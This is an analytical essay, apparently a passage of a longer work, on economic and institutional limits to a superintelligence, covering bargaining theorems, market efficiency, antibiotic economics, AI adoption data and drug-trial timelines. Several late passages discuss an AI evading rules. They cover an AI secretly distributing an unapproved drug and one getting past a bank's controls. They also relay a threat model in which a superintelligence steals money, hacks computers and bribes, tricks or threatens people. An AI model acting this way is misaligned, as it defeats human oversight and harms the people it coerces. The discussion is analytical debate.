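In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the planner would need facts scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper knows which cargo vessels are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses may soon come up for sale. These facts change constantly, and statistics leave them out because they combine things that differ in place and quality.

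Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without knowing why the price rose. Hayek granted that a single mind with all the information might conceivably find the same solution, but he thought no mind could ever have it all. On his argument, greater intelligence would overcome this limit only if it helped to gather the information.

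The economist Oskar Lange took the opposite view, that the difficulty was mostly calculation. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and expected computers to replace it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, revive the question with a model of a head office and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. While only the managers know their neighbourhoods, it is best for them to own the cafés, because ownership rewards them for learning more. AI weakens this argument in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that the head office can copy, and it lets the head office process much more data. In the model, central ownership is sure to be better if

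λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number the head office can handle at once. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without the head office. With 100 cafés and α at 0.5, a head office that can handle ten cafés at once needs λ above 15. If it can handle all 100, it needs a λ of only about 1.5.

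Some companies have centralised in this way. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. These examples show that a large firm can plan its own shops, but both companies still bought supplies and hired workers at market prices, so they don't show that anyone could plan an economy without prices.

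AI could also decentralize decisions. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a café chain's head office has its own knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI gave that knowledge to a café owner, she might not need the chain.

Cosmos Institute's more basic objection is that some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, so even a planner with every survey ever taken would have been misled. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, went ahead anyway, and people bought it.

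But Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and a superintelligence could have noticed that too. It could also have sold a few thousand players as a test and learned from who bought them, as an entrepreneur does. The objection is a good reason to think a planner would need experiments, but a weak reason to think people would always be better at choosing them.

A planner might also reduce the supply of the knowledge it depends on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a model in which people who study their own circumstances also add a little to what everyone knows. In the model, AI advice tailored to each person replaces some of that study, so people add less to shared knowledge.

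### Why worthwhile deals fail

Even when people can easily share what they know, they may have a reason to lie. Suppose a woman owns a piano that is worth £400 to her, and her neighbour would pay up to £600 for it. Any price in between would benefit both. But each knows only their own figure, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The owner is tempted to exaggerate what the piano is worth to her, and the neighbour to understate what he would pay.

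Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade in this situation if taking part is voluntary and no outsider contributes money. Taking part is voluntary if people who know their own value can decline when they expect to lose. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere within a range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that both people pursue their own interests and care only about their average gain.

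The theorem covers even procedures that nobody has thought of yet. A mediator could imitate any procedure by asking both people for their values in private and then playing each person's best strategy for them. Neither would gain by lying, because the mediator would already be doing the best for them that the procedure allowed. Ruling out every procedure in which people do best by telling the truth therefore rules out all the others too.

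In the piano example, the buyer's and seller's values can be put on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for £1,000. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the piano more than the seller did, the average gain would be exactly 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero.

A buyer with value *b* would trade with probability *b*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *b* + *d*, could pretend that hers was *b* and gain *d* more than that buyer whenever a trade took place, or *bd* more on average. To keep her honest, the scheme has to let her gain that much more by telling the truth. Adding up these amounts from 0 to *b* gives *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives 1/6 for the seller. The scheme would therefore have to pay out 1/3 on average, but the trades create only 1/6. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a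 textbook chapter, describes the gains as half of what honesty by both sides would require.

The best possible scheme trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If *x* is the gap between the two values, the average gain is

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x*, from *x* = 1/4 to *x* = 1, which is 9/64.

This is about 84% of the possible 1/6. The scheme misses the 44% of worthwhile trades with the least to gain.

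A simple game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Myerson and Satterthwaite report that, when each responds as well as possible to the other's strategy, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus £250, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus £83. The piano's owner therefore asks for £517, her neighbour offers £483, and there is no sale. A cleverer mediator could not improve on this game's average gain from trade under the same rules.

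The loss can be larger with other ranges and probabilities, but it has a limit. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best scheme always secures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases can secure barely more than that. The best previously known guarantee was about 32%.

The theorem gives little reason to expect a very valuable deal to fail. Suppose our imaginary drug needs an ingredient that another company has patented. If the ingredient is worth far more to the drug maker than to the patent owner, the two will probably agree on a price, though they may waste time haggling.

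### Changing the terms of the bargain

A superintelligence could do better than the theorem allows, but only by dropping one of its assumptions.

| Move | Assumption it drops | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the values from behaviour | Only the buyer knows the buyer's value, and only the seller knows the seller's | Evidence that people can't easily fake |
| Subsidise the trade | No outsider contributes money | An average of £167 for each pair in the piano example |
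| Commit people to the scheme beforehand, or compel them | Nobody who expects to lose has to take part | An enforceable contract or legal authority |
| Bring in more buyers and sellers | There is one buyer and one seller | Enough people trading similar goods |

The system could find a price both would accept without knowing the exact values. If it could tell from their past purchases that the piano was worth more than £500 to the neighbour and less than £500 to the owner, it could propose £500. The two ranges of possible values would no longer overlap, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

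People who know that a system is watching them may change what they do. A buyer who wants a low price can look at a piano once and then pretend to lose interest, using his browsing as a bargaining tactic. The system can infer a buyer's needs more reliably from evidence that would cost him more to fake than he would save. For example, a factory that uses 10,000 bearings a month can't easily act as if it needed only 5,000.

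A subsidy of £167 per pair would raise the average gain from trade by only £26, from £141 to £167. The subsidy isn't wasted, because the buyers and sellers receive it, but someone else has to provide the money. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier schemes by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that secure every worthwhile trade without outside money. But some people would expect to lose from these schemes once they learned their own values, so they would have to commit before then or be forced to take part.

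Intelligence also helps within these limits, because real negotiators fall short of the best outcome the limits allow. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), AI models bargained over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the likely demand. More capable models created more value, but how the two sides divided it depended mostly on how patient the researchers had told each model to be.

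In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five AI models from 2025. When a worthwhile deal was possible, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. This is consistent with the theorem, because agreement was easier than in the piano example. The sellers' minimum prices were always below the item's usual market price, and the buyers' maximum prices were often well above it.

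Bergemann and colleagues also found that a model's success depended heavily on its opponent. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 took 88% of the gains when it bargained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from Google. Against a copy of itself, it took 68%, and part of that came from naming the first price.

### Opponents who make no mistakes

In some games, no amount of intelligence helps against a good enough opponent. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The second player can always answer one with three, two with two and three with one. Each round then removes four counters, so anyone who goes second and follows this rule takes the last counter in the fifth round, even against a superintelligence.

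Larger games can work the same way. In 1988 James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed that the first player can always win at Connect Four, so a superintelligence that moved second would lose to an ordinary laptop running the solution. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a proof that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for a simple two-player form of poker that no opponent could expect to beat by a meaningful amount, though an opponent might still win individual hands through luck.

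These results are weak evidence of how well a superintelligence would do against people, who make mistakes even in games that computers have solved. Most real conflicts also lack a fixed list of moves. A system that had to win the counter game could distract the child, or offer her a prize for letting it go second. Either would break the assumption that the players can only remove counters.

Competition also limits what traders can gain in the stock market. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz explained why prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to obtain. If they did, anyone could learn the information for free from the price, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices couldn't reflect it. Prices therefore have to stay slightly wrong, by just enough to repay the people who do the research.

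In their model, part of an investment's return is knowable at a cost *c* and the rest is pure chance. As long as some traders pay for the information and others don't, the fraction of the knowable variation that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*,

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk and *n* is the ratio of knowable to unknowable variation. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, prices miss about 10.5% of the knowable variation. If AI makes the research ten times cheaper, they miss about 1%. Prices improve, but there is less left to gain by knowing more than the price reveals.

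The argument depends on there being many small traders who can all buy the same information at the same cost. A trader with the only superintelligence would be an exception, and might make a lot of money at first. But its large orders would push prices against it, and rivals could learn from those price changes. If they then obtained similar systems, most of its advantage would disappear, because one trader can beat the market average only if others do worse.

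Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, simulated this kind of competition using traders that forecast with neural networks. The benefit of upgrading to the stronger model fell by 44% as more traders adopted it. When rivals analyse the same public reports and trade on what they find, the price already reflects much of that analysis, so a trader gains less by repeating it.

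Better AI can make prices worse at revealing new facts. Suppose an investor visits a supplier and sees unexpectedly strong orders. If her AI has already inferred most of this from public reports, she trades less on what she saw, and less of it reaches the price. In one of Shimao's calculations, a measure of how clearly prices reveal new private information fell by about 16%. Grossman and Stiglitz's result that cheaper information improves prices therefore depends on which information gets cheaper, and AI lowers the cost of reading reports but not necessarily of visiting suppliers.

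Evidence from real companies is consistent with part of this account, though the effects are small. Across nearly 59,000 quarterly earnings results, adding current market data reduced the forecasting errors of a simple model by 0.60%. A richer model gained less from prices, with its errors falling by 0.14%.

A lone superintelligence might still find plenty of information that market prices don't reflect. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. To profit from the remaining private information, the system would have to infer it from people's trades, and traders would have a reason to disguise their orders.

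### When nobody will pay

A system may also solve a technical problem but fail to make the result available because too few buyers pay for it. The American company Achaogen developed plazomicin, an antibiotic for some infections that resist older drugs. US regulators approved it in June 2018. The company sold less than $1 million worth that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. A few months later, the World Health Organization put plazomicin on its list of essential medicines.

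Selling a new antibiotic is difficult partly because doctors rightly use it sparingly. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs they are often exposed to, so hospitals keep new antibiotics in reserve and treat most patients with cheap old ones. Patients who do need the new drug usually take it for only a week or two. Everyone benefits from having an effective drug in reserve, but hospitals typically pay only for the doses they use.

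Regulators also reduced Achaogen's possible sales by approving plazomicin for complicated urinary infections but not for bloodstream infections, for which they wanted more evidence. But the difficulty wasn't limited to one drug. Melinta Therapeutics, which had four antibiotics on the market, filed for bankruptcy in December 2019.

Since then, AI has made it much easier to find promising molecules. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT trained a model on about 2,300 molecules they had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*. The model identified halicin, a molecule once studied as a diabetes treatment, which cleared resistant infections in mice. In 2023 Stokes and other researchers used a similar method to find abaucin, which works against a dangerous hospital bacterium. In 2025 Collins's group used AI to design new molecules. Two of these worked in mice, one against drug-resistant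 gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a common resistant infection.

None of these molecules had reached the market by the end of 2025. They still had to go through human trials, and better discovery methods don't increase what hospitals pay afterwards. Suppose an antibiotic costs $100 million to find and $300 million to test, then brings in $40 million a year for ten years and costs $25 million a year to make, monitor and sell. The company spends $400 million before launch and earns $150 million over the next ten years. If AI makes discovery free, the company still loses $150 million.

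A superintelligence might also make the trials and manufacturing much cheaper. The assumption that an antibiotic is expensive to develop after its discovery would then no longer hold. In the example, the company would break even if finding and testing the drug cost $150 million in total, but investors would want a profit for taking ten years of risk.

Someone could instead subsidise the drug, so that sales wouldn't have to cover the costs. The non-profit GARDP, for example, led the main trial of zoliflodacin, a gonorrhoea treatment that US regulators approved in December 2025. A superintelligence that earned money elsewhere could pay for antibiotics itself, if its owners agreed.

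Governments can also change what they pay for. In 2022 England's health service began paying a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million for access to each of two antibiotics, so the companies' income from it no longer depended on how many doses hospitals used. But England is too small a market to support a new antibiotic by itself. The PASTEUR Act, which would set up a larger scheme in the United States, was introduced in 2020 and had not passed Congress by the end of 2025. A superintelligence could design a better payment scheme or argue for one, but a government would still have to adopt it.

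The market for antibiotics is unusual. If our imaginary drug worked, doctors would want to give it to every suitable patient, and its maker could probably earn a good return. So anyone who claims that a useful invention won't reach people because nobody will pay for it should explain why its users or their governments wouldn't pay.

The evidence from Achaogen that antibiotics lose money is weaker than a mathematical proof and could become outdated if payment rules change. The results about bargaining and solved games have been proved mathematically, but they hold only under the rules they assume. They support the claim that a superintelligence won't secure every worthwhile trade between two people unless it has a subsidy, better information or the power to compel them, but they leave open whether it will ever obtain one of those.

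## The view that institutions set the pace

Achaogen's antibiotic had too few paying customers, but even an invention that people want and can afford may take decades to change how they live and work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take that long. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of new AI methods, such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption follows when people and firms decide to use the products. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require firms, laws and social norms to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think these later steps will determine how quickly AI affects the economy.

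Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". If so, it would cover a superintelligence as well as today's chatbots. But they describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and decline to say what comes after it. Using the argument to deny that a superintelligence could do something may therefore take it further than they would.

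Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Narayanan's slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology* list benchmarks for methods, trials with working professionals for products, surveys for early use, and economic statistics for the full effect. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is different from lawyers' daily work, so the score doesn't show how useful GPT-4 is to them.

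### Why use spreads slowly

Where mistakes can do serious harm, people want evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it. Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, sold a tool meant to warn doctors when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was for someone with sepsis.

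Narayanan and Kapoor blame one of the tool's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so this input made the tool look good on old records. It was no help on the ward, because a doctor who had ordered antibiotics didn't need the warning. A superintelligence would probably avoid this mistake. But a hospital can't tell from a test score whether a system has a similar flaw, so it would still want to try the system on its own patients.

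Safety also limits how quickly products improve. AlphaZero could lose millions of chess games to itself without hurting anybody, so it mastered the game in hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and collect more data. This took more than two decades because companies could put only a limited number of imperfect cars on public roads at each stage.

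A second cause of delay is that people have to reorganise their work. According to the economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. At first, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. They also had to hire and train workers differently.

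A superintelligence in 1882 might have thought of the better layout at once, but factory owners would still have had working steam engines and multi-storey buildings, and good financial reasons to keep them until they wore out. Better thinking could therefore have removed only part of the delay in those 40 years, and nobody has measured how much.

Staff in organisations also know many things that nobody has written down. A ward manager may know that one surgeon's operations always overrun, and the timetable may work only because the manager allows for this. An AI system trained on documents would have to learn such things on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this learning to happen separately in each industry and sometimes in each organisation, partly because hospitals and firms don't want to share sensitive data.

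Finally, some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of an economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. This combines a prediction with a moral judgement. Someone could agree that a government shouldn't let an AI test tax policies on whole cities and still expect some government to allow it.

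### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about AI itself comes from an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people about 25% more productive while they use it, this use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

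Use has since grown quickly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

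Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Under a presidential order, the questionnaire has called ordinary AI "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, which may confuse some respondents.

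Other counts of firms using AI are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of Ramp's business customers were paying for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp issues business payment cards, and its customers may be keener on new technology than most firms. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

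The share of workers who count as AI users also depends on how often they must use it to qualify. In a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Another study involving Gallup put weekly use at 28% (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

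So far, most firms report little effect from AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. In a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on total employment.

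These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use comes well before large effects, but they are averages, and workers differ widely. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers didn't use AI regularly. Another 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If other workers can eventually use AI as those 9% do, the effects will become much larger even without further progress in AI.

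AI is also spreading fast compared with electricity. If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by 7.3 percentage points every 11 months, it will pass half in late 2029. But all these surveys cover tools that people have to direct, so they are weaker evidence about a system that could run a project by itself.

### The drug that reached the speed of traffic

The drug rentosertib shows how much time AI can save and where the remaining delays come from. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. About half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

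Insilico's software analysed data from scarred tissue, along with papers and patents, and picked out TNIK, a protein that drug makers had largely ignored in this disease. Another program then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug ready for the final laboratory and animal tests before human trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) says early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, while its own projects average 12 to 18 months, with chemists making only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

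The next steps also went quickly. The first safety tests in people were complete about 30 months after the project began, according to AJMC, a medical news publisher. Insilico then ran a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. Seventeen patients took a placebo, and the rest were split equally among three doses of the drug. Phase 2 trials look for early signs that a drug works, but the main purpose of this one was to check safety.

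Doctors also measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The groups were small, and the placebo group's true average change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 116 millilitres to a rise of 76. The gap between the groups was about 1.8 times as large as chance would typically produce, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The result justified a larger trial but didn't establish that the drug works.

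According to Insilico Medicine's announcement, the first patient in that larger trial, called Phase 3, received the drug in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's more detailed timetable. The right-hand column below is an interpretation added to that timetable.

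| Stage | Planned end | Length | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 months | Finding suitable patients at about 50 hospitals |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 months | The speed of the disease, and the evidence regulators expect |
| Analyse the first results | December 2029 | 1 month | Staff work |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 months | Rules about what an application must contain |
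| Get a decision | September 2030 | 6 months | The regulator's review |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the work before human trials, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". He says the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the project should take almost 11 years. Even if AI had designed the molecule instantly, the project would still take more than nine years.

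The longest remaining stage takes so long mainly because patients and hospitals are in short supply, and much less because of biology or rules. Each hospital has to find only six or seven patients, or about one every four months. With four times as many hospitals recruiting at the same rate, enrolment would take six or seven months instead of 26. That would cost more and require more doctors, and each new hospital would need permission to take part.

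Biology accounts for at most 12 months. Lungs scar slowly, so a drug that slows the scarring needs time to show its effect, but that time isn't fixed at a year. Regulators approved the existing drugs for this disease largely on measurements of breathing over about a year, rather than on deaths. The earlier trial found a difference after 12 weeks, though such a short trial can't show whether the benefit lasts.

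How much the rules delay someone depends on what they are waiting for. Someone who wants to know whether rentosertib works would gain at most nine months without the application and review, because the trial would still be necessary. A patient who wants to take the drug now is waiting almost entirely because of the rules, since the company could otherwise start selling it immediately. At least half of the people diagnosed in September 2026 will probably have died by September 2030. But patients who took the drug now would be relying on a comparison between 18 people and 17, and it might turn out to be useless or harmful.

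The rules can also be flexible. Drug makers often run a second, larger Phase 2 trial to choose a dose before starting Phase 3. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico planned to skip this second trial in China and combine it with Phase 3 in the United States.

### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users of AI set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. A hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff before it could use a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. The project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Much of this use had no formal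 approval, and some of it violated company policy.

On this view, AI spreads differently from electricity because it is very general and in some ways much like a person. Factories had to change their buildings to suit electric motors, whereas a lawyer can consult a language model as she would a junior colleague, without changing much else. A more advanced system could do much of the work of adoption itself. It could read a firm's files, ask staff about things nobody had written down, connect itself to the old software and teach people how to work with it. Organisations might then take weeks rather than years to learn to use it.

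Competition puts pressure on organisations that are slow to adopt AI. If one accountancy firm uses AI to do audits at half the price, its rivals can copy it or lose their clients. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. Some organisations will resist for decades, as some government archives have resisted computers, but the AI Futures Project thinks they won't matter much. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop them from using AI to build better AI.

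The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The project therefore argues that self-driving cars took two decades because the software learned inefficiently, and that future systems may learn from much less data.

This is a strong reply about learning to drive, but weaker about proving that a car is safe. American drivers have roughly 1.25 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles. If a new kind of car drives *m* miles without one, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*m*. Showing that it is at least as safe as human drivers therefore takes

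3 ÷ (1.25 × 10⁻⁸) = 240 million miles

without a single fatal accident. A thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need almost five years, however quickly the software had learned. Ten thousand cars would need six months, and a regulator could get an earlier answer by counting injuries instead of deaths. We let teenagers drive after a short test because we have long experience of how people like them drive, and a new machine has no such record.

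### What Narayanan and Kapoor answered

Narayanan and Kapoor addressed several of the same arguments in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, though they chose not to reply point by point. They say people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

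That example also supports the opposing view. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a thinking model, and according to the guide, use of these models rose dramatically. A product change removed most of the obstacle without requiring users to change their habits.

The guide's answer about doctors is better. Many uses of AI in risky professions aren't themselves risky, such as typing up dictated notes. In American Medical Association surveys, only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. A second opinion is also a sensible use of an unreliable tool, because the doctor still makes the decision and can be sued over it. The 76% figure comes from a broader question, so both results may be right. By early October 2026, AI was at least not spreading more slowly in medicine than elsewhere.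 Kent Applied found in Census Bureau figures that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that weren't causing the delay, since earlier computers had already made those parts faster. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the case may not end any sooner. Competition speeds up lawyers' adoption of AI, as the AI Futures Project expects, but their clients gain little.

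The sharpest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects such AI to become capable enough to overcome the other obstacles, partly by influencing the officials who maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a better design wouldn't remove them. For example, a faster AI wouldn't make the air traffic agency replace its equipment. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

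### Not allowed and not able

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of the essay, accepts that institutions may be slow to adopt AI but argues that slow adoption is not evidence about what the technology can do.

The objection is right about only some tasks. Suppose a superintelligence has designed the imaginary drug that cuts five-year deaths from 10% to 8%. Without approval, the owner isn't allowed to sell it. But a chemist could still make the pills, and they would work just as well for patients who took them. So if the task is to save lives, the lack of approval is a weak reason to say that a superintelligence can't do it.

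If the task is to get the drug approved, a system can't complete it without the regulator's permission. A system that secretly treated every patient might save thousands of lives, but it still wouldn't have an approved drug. Someone who predicts that no superintelligence will get this drug approved within a year can therefore point to the regulator's rules and timetable.

That denial holds only while and where the current rules apply. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. If one country requires data on deaths at five years and another accepts a blood test at three months, the drug may be on sale in the second while the trial for the first is still enrolling patients. A careful denial would therefore specify the country and the rule.

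Rules also have to affect what the system does. A well-behaved superintelligence might obey them because it respects them, as Amodei assumes. Otherwise they work mainly through people. A court can fine the company that runs the system, and a medical board can take away the licence of a doctor who prescribes an illegal drug. This works fairly well for medicines, because many people have to make, ship and prescribe them and each has something to lose, but less well for anything that software can do alone on a rented computer in another country.

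For the same reason, slow diffusion gives little protection against deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a May 2026 newsletter post, much as Jones does, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case against extreme measures to prevent misuse therefore depends mainly on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers and how well society can prepare, not on slow diffusion.

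Institutions can sometimes make a forbidden act impossible. A bank that forbids its clerks to send more than £10,000 without a manager's signature can also program its computers to refuse such payments, so that a dishonest clerk can't send the money. An AI system doing the clerk's job could disobey the written rule, and it could also exceed the programmed limit if it found a way past the bank's software or its managers.

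## Can a superintelligence remove the constraints instead of waiting for them?

People could fix a shortage of laboratories, a slow regulator or a five-year wait for results, and a superintelligence might be good at doing so. Routing around a constraint means reaching the same goal in a way that avoids it, such as measuring a reliable blood marker instead of waiting five years to count deaths. People who disagree about what a superintelligence could do often agree on which constraints exist today but differ over how long they would last once a superintelligence started working on them.

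### Held back at first

Amodei expects the five limiting factors listed earlier to hold AI back heavily at first. Over time, he writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", and only the laws of physics stay fixed. He suggests AI could develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals. It could also help build a bigger particle accelerator, improve the clinical trial system, or help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

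Amodei still thinks some delay is unavoidable. He is open to the idea that AI could fit 1,000 years of biological progress into five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, even though that pace would be no faster on average. More researchers can run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to follow others and new equipment usually needs several attempts, so even the first results take some time to arrive. In an interview that *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses.

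Sceptics rightly point out that each workaround for a constraint needs inputs or cooperation of its own. A new jurisdiction needs a government to pass the laws and patients willing to enrol there. A dish of cells can replace an animal only after someone has checked its results against what happens in people. Meeting these requirements takes time and effort, but the workaround may still be quicker than the original route.

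Suppose an ordinary trial of the imaginary drug takes seven years, two to enrol the patients and five to follow them. Proving that a blood marker predicts survival takes six years, and a trial that uses the marker then takes one. The marker saves no time on the first drug, because six plus one is seven, but the trial of every later drug takes one year instead of seven. Someone in year one could correctly predict both that no new drug for this disease will pass a trial within five years and that the seven-year wait will disappear.

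### Doing without people

The need for human cooperation may be the hardest constraint to remove, because people run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that any AI needs. Some sceptics argue that a superintelligence could escape this dependence quickly only with advanced nanotechnology, which could make what it needed from local materials. They expect such technology to take at least a year of real experiments. Until the technology worked, an AI that brought down human civilisation would lose its own electricity supply.

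Their opponents reply that a superintelligence could depend on people and still get its way. Within days or weeks it might earn or steal a lot of money and break into computers all over the world. It could then hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing the physical work. They point out that Stalin took over a country without superhuman intelligence. The sceptics think Stalin's career supports their side, because he spent years making and breaking alliances and took over a state and an industry that already existed.

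The opponents also offer a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the AI has plenty of time to rebuild a chip industry. Its factories could draw circuits with electron beams, which is too slow to be profitable today but needs much simpler machines than current factories use.

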